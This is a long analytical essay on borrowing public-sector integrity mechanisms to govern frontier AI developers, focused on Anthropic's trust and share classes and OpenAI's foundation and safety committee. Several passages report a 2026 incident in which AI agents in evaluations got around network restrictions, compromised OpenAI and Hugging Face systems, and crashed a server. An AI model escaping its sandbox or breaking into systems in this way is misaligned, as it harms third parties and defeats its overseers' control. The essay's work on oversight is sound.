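# Public-sector integrity rules applied to private AI developers

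## What public-sector integrity rules are and why they are applied to AI companies

Public-sector integrity rules are the laws, codes and offices that governments use to stop officials from using their positions for private gain. They cover, for example, who may read an agency's files, what shares a minister may hold, and what a department may do to an employee who reports a superior. Researchers and some of the companies themselves now propose similar arrangements for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

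The rules start from the idea that an official holds power on someone else's behalf. The ethics rules for US federal employees open with the line "Public service is a public trust" and place loyalty to the Constitution and the law above private gain (*Basic obligation of public service*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). An official is like a trustee who looks after property for a beneficiary, and in both cases the person doing the job knows more about it than the people who entrusted it to them. For example, an official who picks a contractor has read all the bids, which taxpayers haven't seen. If that official also owns shares in one of the bidders, they have a reason to choose that bidder over a better one, and there is a fair chance that nobody will notice.

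People entrusted with power are likely to abuse it when they have both private knowledge and a chance of private gain. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. An integrity mechanism is a rule or body meant to make people use entrusted power for its stated ends. It tries to remove either the private knowledge or the private gain.

### Four families of rule

Most of these mechanisms fall into four groups, and the United States has a statute for each. The details matter because a company that copies a public rule can keep its name but omit the part that made it work.

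An oversight body is a group outside management that can examine, correct or stop management's decisions. The *Inspector General Act of 1978* placed one kind of overseer, the inspector general, in twelve U.S. departments and agencies. An inspector general investigates the agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can also remove them, but must give both houses the reasons. The agency head has general supervision of the inspector general but may not block an audit, investigation or subpoena, and the inspector general can see all the agency's records. Twice a year, the inspector general reports significant problems and any earlier recommendations the agency has not carried out. The agency head must send this report to Congress within thirty days, or within seven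 for a separate report on a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, and may add comments. The inspector general cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so the office's strength is that the agency head cannot keep its findings from Congress.

Conflict-of-interest rules address private interests that could sway, or appear to sway, a decision someone makes for others. In the United States, the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created the Office of Government Ethics, which directs conflict-of-interest policy for the whole executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Government Ethics* (2022). Under the act, senior officials file reports on their finances, a reviewer has sixty days to check each one, and members of the public can get copies. A reviewer who finds a problem can call for the official to sell the asset (divestiture), put assets in a blind trust,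 where a trustee manages them without telling the owner what they are, change duties, or resign. A milder, everyday remedy is recusal, which means stepping aside from a particular decision. In the original act, the civil penalty for a knowingly false report was at most $5,000, and the steps for resolving a conflict did not apply to the president or vice-president, who only had to file. Enforcement is a weak point more generally. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* reports that countries meet on average 85% of the criteria for conflict-of-interest rules but 42% of those for practice.

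A duty of disclosure is an obligation to give specified information to the public, a regulator or an oversight body. Freedom-of-information law is the broadest example. The US version dates from 4 July 1966, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains how it works. Virtually anyone can request a federal agency's records, for any reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, covering matters like national security and personal privacy. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue. The judge then considers the question afresh, and the agency bears the burden of proof. The Supreme Court has described part of the law's purpose as "to check against corruption". The law covers the records of federal agencies and gives nobody a right to a private company's files.

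Whistleblower protection, the last family of rules, relies on people who already know about wrongdoing. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation. Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978, found the protection inadequate, and replaced it with a stronger law in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*. That law, the *Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989*, declares that employees who report wrongdoing serve the public interest. Congress was dissatisfied with the results and later strengthened the law again. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) lists gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as grounds for a protected disclosure, alongside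 breaches of law. The danger category matters most for AI, since a developer could take a serious risk without breaking any statute.

The families of rules depend on one another. For example, an investigator with full access to the files still needs someone to identify the right one. The 1978 inspector general law lets employees bring complaints to the inspector general, who must normally keep their names confidential, and forbids managers to punish them for it.

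### The Seven Principles of Public Life

The best-known statement of the norms behind the statutes is British. After the "cash for questions" scandal in the House of Commons, Prime Minister John Major set up a standing committee in 1994 to recommend improvements in public conduct. In its first report, its first chairman, Lord Nolan, presented seven principles as a restatement of what already underpinned public life (Committee on Standards in Public Life, *The Nolan Principles*, 2024).

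*The Seven Principles of Public Life* (1995) are selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. Each is defined in a sentence or two, some of them quite demanding. Selflessness means acting "solely in terms of the public interest". Integrity includes declaring and resolving private interests. Openness means withholding information only for "clear and lawful reasons", and accountability means submitting to whatever scrutiny is necessary. The text sets a standard for judging conduct but contains no penalties or procedure, so enforcement depends on other rules.

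The principles also apply to people "in other sectors delivering public services". That wording presumably covers a company that runs a benefits system for a ministry, but it does not obviously cover one that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, however many people the model affects. Anyone who wants to hold frontier developers to these norms therefore has to argue by analogy.

### The case for the analogy

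The argument that leading AI companies should answer to the public interest predates the widespread use of chatbots. Schuett (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, summarised a paper written with Peter Cihon and Seth Baum that made this argument. Since then, the companies' decisions have become more consequential.

Those decisions now look much like rule-making. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) points out that model providers write the "constitutions", guardrails and safety layers that shape what people around the world can say and find out. Abiri calls this "de facto public authority" that never passed through the ordinary channels of public authorisation. Anthropic's account of its own governance, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion through economics. Customers and suppliers can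 bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no way to charge for a risk that the company imposes on it. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to protect outsiders less as these spillovers grow, and it thinks AI's may be larger than any before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called AI companies themselves the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users, and asked for scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves.

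AI companies also hold private knowledge. Abiri distinguishes the opacity of the models, which even experts struggle to interpret, from the opacity companies choose by keeping data and internals as trade secrets. A 2026 case involved some of both. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three break-ins into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth.

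One company's admission prompted another's search, which is decent evidence that disclosure has some effect. It is weaker evidence that outside access would have caught the problem early, because OpenAI's engineers had the data and still missed it for weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more worried about what happens after somebody notices a problem. They write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

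Finally, several developers have bound themselves to a public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic each pair a public benefit corporation with a body that guards the company's mission (Fortune, 2026). If a company declares that it works for humanity, it seems fair to ask who checks that it does. Legally, the declaration commits the company to less than the name "public benefit corporation" suggests.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

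A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Delaware's version matters here because most large US companies incorporate there. It requires the founding certificate to name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company wanted a structure that would commit it to safety while letting investors make money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

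Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve, which is a very easy standard to meet. The stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. For a company worth $500 billion, 2% comes to $10 billion, so going public would let far more investors bring a case.

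The company's reporting duty is also owed only to its stockholders. At least every two years, it must give them a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit, judged by standards its own board has adopted. The company's charter or bylaws may require it to publish the statement or get an outside certificate, but the statute does not.

This corporate form has weaker safeguards than the four families of public rules. It includes no outside overseer, no right of public access and no protection for employees who speak up. It also explicitly relaxes the standard for conflicts of interest, so owning the company's stock does not in itself count as a conflict when a director weighs profit against the public benefit. A federal official with a comparable stake in a decision could expect to have to sell the stake or step aside.

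Anthropic's account acknowledges that the form gives directors "legal latitude" to consider the public without making them accountable to it. The company therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's status. But the public's protection under this form depends on the directors' consciences and any safeguards the company chooses to add.

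### The case against

The most basic objection is that companies have owners. A minister does not own the ministry, so a rule that forbids the minister to profit from its decisions deprives nobody of anything legitimate. Investors, however, put money into a frontier developer in order to profit, and companies often pay directors in shares so that they will want profit too. The public rule, if applied unchanged, would forbid what the company exists to do. A workable version has to single out particular decisions or people where the profit motive is dangerous.

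Companies also have trade secrets and, unlike government departments, competitors who can take their customers. A developer that publishes detailed safety evidence may reveal how its model works, and one that stops to fix a problem may find that others carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. They therefore ask developers to begin by publishing who holds which power and how decisions get made, which reveals no technical information and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

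Companies already face real accountability. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, customers can enforce contracts, and people injured by a product can go to court. But according to Anthropic's own analysis, the main powers in corporate law belong to stockholders and push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Outsiders can sue under liability law, though usually after the damage is done, which is little help if the concern is a catastrophe.

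Abiri shares the concern about private power but raises a deeper difficulty. Nobody elected these companies, and no elected body gave them the job. A company that sets up court-like panels and writes its rules in legal language may well become less arbitrary. But in Abiri's account, imitating legal institutions can only justify how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power at all. Abiri wants the public to write the rules, through binding law and channels for affected people to contest them.

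This objection is right that integrity rules don't make an AI developer's power legitimate, but the rules are still useful. Conflict-of-interest rules for civil servants don't make a government legitimate either, but they make it harder to loot. AI developers resemble public officials in that both can use private knowledge for private gain, but they differ in where their power comes from. An excellent oversight body would make a developer safer to deal with, but it would not give the developer a mandate from the public.

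Some critics argue that democratic regulation is the proper remedy, and that company rules imitating government may hinder it by persuading legislators that the problem is already being handled. There is evidence for part of this view. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies' voluntary safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors behind expensive training runs will not accept limits on returns. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats later events as proof. The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on what safeguards a model needs. Until 2026 it included a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments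 Alone* (2026) reports that a revision of 25 February 2026 removed almost all of that promise, and that the company's chief scientist said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

So companies do drop rules they wrote for themselves. The evidence on whether such rules delay legislation is poor in both directions. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They note that banking supervision started as an agreement among the supervised banks and only later became law. This is encouraging, but a list of established mechanisms tends to leave out voluntary rules that failed or that delayed legislation for a decade. At least one developer is also asking for legislation. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that governments should see unsafe frontier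 models "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Some proposals fit neither camp. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give most of the work to competing private bodies, which would write the standards, run the evaluations and hold developers to a heightened standard of care, in the hope that competition will produce better methods of oversight than a government would prescribe. The Just Security article, written by a founding member of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, calls for a layer of oversight independent of both companies and states. Both proposals raise the question of who would pay the overseers and who would choose them.

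### Where a company rule comes from

A company rule that looks like a public-sector one can be borrowed directly, borrowed indirectly, or similar by coincidence. If the rule was borrowed, a designer can look up how the original performed and check what was lost in copying it. The public rule's record is a much weaker guide when the similarity is a coincidence.

A company's rule can resemble a public-sector integrity rule without being based on one. For example, Anthropic requires that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, which is similar to a rule in a government ethics code. But Anthropic credits the trust's design to corporate lawyers and legal scholars, describes it as an experiment in corporate governance, and does not cite a public office as the model.

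When the borrowing is indirect, the rule reaches the developer through corporate, audit or safety regulation. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some people in the industry want independent evaluators to question developers the way auditors already question their accounts. This proposal is modeled on the financial audit, which companies know well and few would think of as part of government.

A direct borrowing is a rule whose creators say they copied it from government, such as a proposal to model company safety teams on independent agencies. The clearest working example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what the company may remove from its platforms. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly conceived it as a "Supreme Court" for Facebook. Like a court, the board issues reasoned opinions, and its decisions on individual cases bind the company. But Meta chose many of the first members, and unlike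 a real supreme court, the board gets all its funding from the company it judges, because Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for it.

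## Creating an oversight body that can overrule management

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions after the company makes them. That works well enough for a deleted post, which can be restored, but a frontier developer's riskiest decisions, such as releasing a model, may be impossible to reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each set up a body that can constrain management before it acts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a model's release.

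### Design choices

The strength of an oversight body depends on who appoints its members, who can remove them, what information they can get, what they can order, and who can change or abolish the body. The US inspector general is a useful comparison because the law keeps the agency head from controlling most of these things.

Agency heads do not choose their own inspectors general. If a company's management chooses its overseers, they will probably share management's outlook. This can happen without bad faith, because a chief executive looking for people with good judgment will tend to see it in friends and former colleagues. The members could instead elect their own successors, but somebody still has to choose the first members, who will probably pick people like themselves.

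If management can dismiss the overseers, the threat of dismissal is usually enough to deter them from overruling it. A duty to explain each removal, like the one that protects inspectors general, discourages dismissal but still allows it. Short renewable terms can have the same effect as a power of dismissal, because whoever decides on renewals can drop a troublesome member without explaining why.

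Overseers who rely on management's briefings can only object to what management tells them. A company can promise its overseers the same access to records that an inspector general has, but part-time board members have little time to use it. They need staff who work for them rather than for the chief executive.

Some oversight bodies can only advise, some choose the directors, and some can approve or forbid a particular act. Inspectors general don't need the power to give orders because they report to Congress. A private body has no legislature to report to, so it needs either the power to give orders or the right to publish its findings. If a body can overrule management only on "safety" questions and management decides which questions those are, management can keep the body out of anything inconvenient.

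An agency head who wants to abolish the inspector general's office has to persuade Congress to change the law. A company's charter is easier to change, and if management controls the necessary votes, it can abolish the oversight body as soon as the two seriously disagree. A body that nobody can change is also risky, because its members may be incompetent or act improperly. A sensible compromise is to require people outside management to approve any changes to the body, provided they are independent of management.

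### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The first hard test of such a body was at OpenAI, where a nonprofit's board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later Altman was back and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal were leaving.

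An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, though people still dispute exactly what happened. We therefore can't infer from the episode how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model. But it shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to enforce the decision.

The board was in a weak position because a frontier developer depends on its researchers and on investors who pay for its computing power. If both leave, the directors keep their legal authority but have little left to govern. The board's stated reason for removing Altman probably made this worse. It did not identify anything specific that he had concealed, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to him and whatever stake they had in the company's success.

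An oversight body that expects to overrule management should prepare its evidence beforehand and be ready to show it to staff and investors. It also needs a milder power than dismissing the chief executive, such as the power to delay a model by a month. A delay is far less disruptive for everyone, so a board is more likely to attempt it and to succeed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has seats for five trustees and is separate from the company's board of directors. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and sitting trustees elect new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. Management therefore has no vote on new trustees, although the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble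 of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's power comes from a special class of shares. Under the original 2023 design, these shares let the trustees elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and added a special share for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened the sale, sets out five classes of stock:

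| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
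| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' share of that vote is enough to decide all three. The trust fills the other four, and its directors can outvote the other three only if all four agree. One of the trust's four seats needs additional approval, as Zinner notes, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

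One empty seat is enough to remove the trust's majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet appointed a replacement. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. So for about five months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

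The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own ordinary shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares for each of the seven, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of these as non-voting Class N shares. That leaves at most 11.4 billion Class A shares, of which the founders would own about 15%. Fifteen per cent of the remaining 49.9% of the vote is a little over 7%, which brings the founders' combined share to roughly 57%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would shrink the extra 7% but not affect the 50.1%.

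The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust may well eventually hold the most power at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

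Until then, only a coalition can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders do so if the employees join them. The employees would vote through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, while Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) described them as a vote on specified protections.

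Anyone relying on the trust should check the exact majorities in the final charter and the trust agreement, because small differences matter a great deal. If the rule were two-thirds of the general vote, for example, the founders would need only about a fifth of the Class A votes they do not already own for an override. A separate employee vote would make an override harder, but those employees work for a company the founders run.

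Anthropic's founders and staff could vote to overrule the trustees, forming a coalition much like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when employees revolted over a dismissal on which they had no vote. There is a reasonable case for giving founders and staff this power, since trustees who elect each other need some outside check, and employees know more about the company's safety than most stockholders do. But the check is least reliable when a popular founder wants to release a model and the trustees object.

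### Is the trust powerless?

Some critics have long argued that Anthropic's trust has no real power. They pointed out that investors could override the trustees under conditions the company had not disclosed. They worried that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to do so, or that an activist investor could buy enough, replace the management with people more focused on profit, and sell its shares at a gain. In June 2026, Fortune covered a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

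The new share structure removes most of the danger from outside investors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their Class N shares have no general vote. An activist who bought every Class A share would still hold only 49.9% of the general vote. The trust has also used its power to appoint directors. By loops's count, it had chosen three sitting directors by October: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan.

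Other parts of the criticism are better supported. As Popular AI points out, Anthropic states in the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees choose directors and advise the board and leadership. In October, Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can choose. loops found no way in the charter for stockholders to override the trust and concluded that the mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement. Even converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes of stock.

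The trustees may also lack the expertise to judge a dangerous model. The four at the time of the filing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. All are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

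The trust can replace most of Anthropic's board, and so change who runs the company, provided that the founders and employees don't combine against it. It is therefore not powerless, but it has much less influence over management's day-to-day decisions.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's arrangement came from a public office using its own powers directly on the company, whereas Anthropic's came out of corporate law and only resembles a public office.

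It could do so because OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vague a group to protect themselves, so the law makes state attorneys general responsible for protecting them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general has similar duties towards charities that do business or hold assets there.

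The attorneys general gained their leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. The two were willing to link the review to OpenAI's conduct, and in September 2025 they warned its board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). Bonta told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce it.

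In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation), sets out the conditions most fully. The foundation owns about 26% of the company, but a special class of stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

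When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is a much stricter duty than directors have in an ordinary public benefit corporation, where they must balance the two.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A board resolution of September 2024 gave the committee this authority, and the attorneys general later made it harder to withdraw. The foundation must notify California before making any material change to the committee's powers, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions.

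The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of its meetings. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety. This access is generous by corporate standards but more limited than an inspector general's, because management largely decides what the directors see.

California can also monitor OpenAI after the deal. Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its power over directors. California can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court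 if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

### Weaknesses in OpenAI's structure

The agreement gives California advance notice and a chance to sue, but no simple veto. The foundation's own board decides whether to give up the foundation's special stock, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when the same people serve on both boards. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

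The conditions do little to reduce the overlap. They required that, within a year, at least one foundation director besides Kolter not serve on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Lack of staff may be a bigger problem. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The coalition was more worried in a later review (Not For Private Gain, 2026), which found no public evidence that the foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court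 that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety", even though the foundation has a committee that can overrule the company on safety.

The foundation could fix this without anyone's permission. Under California's memorandum, the company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the foundation's board has not asked for more.

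The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was the structure's first serious test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a security evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

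A power to halt releases would not have helped here, because the trouble arose in training and testing. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could presumably have demanded stricter isolation or a pause. But engineers were making the important decisions within days or hours, and a committee of part-time directors can't intervene in decisions it hasn't heard about. OpenAI has also not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had a right to approve resuming a risky evaluation.

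OpenAI plans to go public, and these powers may not last if it does. One commentator told Fortune that if the structure lowered OpenAI's valuation, it would be no surprise to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, but their successors may care less about AI or more about keeping a large employer in the state.

### Who can stop one dangerous release?

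Suppose a developer is about to release a model that some of its own testers think is too dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. If they choose to go ahead, the Safety and Security Committee can order a halt without dismissing anyone or winning a stockholder vote.

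Overruling management would take longer at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker of having seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a release. The trustees could advise against it. If management ignored them, they could replace some of the directors, and the new board could then tell the chief executive to stop or find a new one. This could take weeks, and OpenAI's board attempted the last step, replacing the chief executive, in 2023. The charter in force before the public offering did require Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but selling access to a model through Anthropic's own service might not count as a transfer.

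OpenAI's committee has also used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter also said the company had not pushed back. This is the best available evidence that such a body can restrain a frontier developer, and it partly answers Weissman. But it comes only from the committee's own chair, who did not identify the models or the risks, and the company may not have pushed back because the committee asked only for things that management could easily give. There is no comparable report of Anthropic's trust blocking a release, or removing a director to change a decision.

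The testimony became public only because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued its leaders. Musk lost, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might still be arguing about whether the committee had ever acted. Whoever designs an oversight body can avoid this by requiring it to publish each use of its powers, with technical details removed where necessary.

OpenAI's committee is the better model for stopping a single release, because its authority applies to the release decision itself and an agreement with a public official makes that authority awkward to remove. Anthropic's trust is more separate from the company's board, because its trustees are not also directors. A developer could combine the two by appointing overseers who stay off the board, can halt a release, and have their own staff to read the test results.

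## Giving internal safety and audit teams independence

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a dangerous release, but it may not learn of the danger, because its members are part-time and the people who run the tests work for management. Most boards are in a similar position. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that outside directors depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell directors what they think the directors want to hear.

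A safety warning can fail to reach the board even if nobody lies. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can plan a serious cyberattack. The team leader thinks the test was unrealistic and asks for another one. The chief executive then gets a summary that mentions mixed results, and the board gets a slide that lists cyber risk as within limits. Each person made a defensible judgment, but they all work for the chief executive, and they probably all gain if the model ships on time.

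A board can respond by protecting the people who assess risk from the executives above them, as Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, has proposed. Or it can employ someone else to check the risk assessors' work, as Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI has proposed.

### Safety teams modelled on independent agencies

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) is the clearest example in this field of a proposal borrowed directly from government. It starts from US agencies that the president doesn't directly control, such as the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve could overheat the economy before every election and leave the damage for later. Its leaders therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president needs a good reason to remove one. The agency also funds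 itself with interest from the government securities it holds, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money.

In an AI company the temptation is a profitable release, not an election. Caputo would give the company's safety teams four similar protections:

- **Removal:** management could not dismiss members freely.
- **Appointment:** the board would have to ratify new members. At present it is at most consulted.
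- **Money:** a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth would pay for the teams, so that members who stand up to the chief executive needn't fear for their livelihoods.
- **Reporting:** the teams would report directly to the board or a similar body.

These protections are much weaker on their own. If the chief executive can dismiss a team's members, they will write cautious reports even if the reports go straight to the board.

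Caputo admits that American law has been moving against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 case in which the Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss the head of a consumer finance agency. The objection to such agencies is that they obstruct an elected president. Caputo replies that a government's executive branch at least exists to serve the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. A simpler reply is that chief executives are not elected. Their authority comes from the board, which can withhold some of it.

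Unlike the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates itself, Caputo's proposed safety teams would only give advice. They would also be easier to abolish than the Fed, because a board that creates such a team by resolution can abolish it the same way. Caputo accepts that these teams would not replace outside regulation.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Caputo's worked example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company. OpenAI created it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding what safeguards the models need.

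In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to leadership and the board. Leadership decided how to respond, and the board could overrule it. The chief executive appointed the group's chair and members after consulting the board, and nothing in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework protected them from removal. If the Preparedness team saw a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was therefore expected to oversee the chief executive using information from people the chief executive had appointed.

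OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revision of April that year, fixed none of this:

| Protection | First framework, as Caputo described it | Framework of April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Chief executive, after consulting the board | Chief executive or a delegate, with no stated role for the board |
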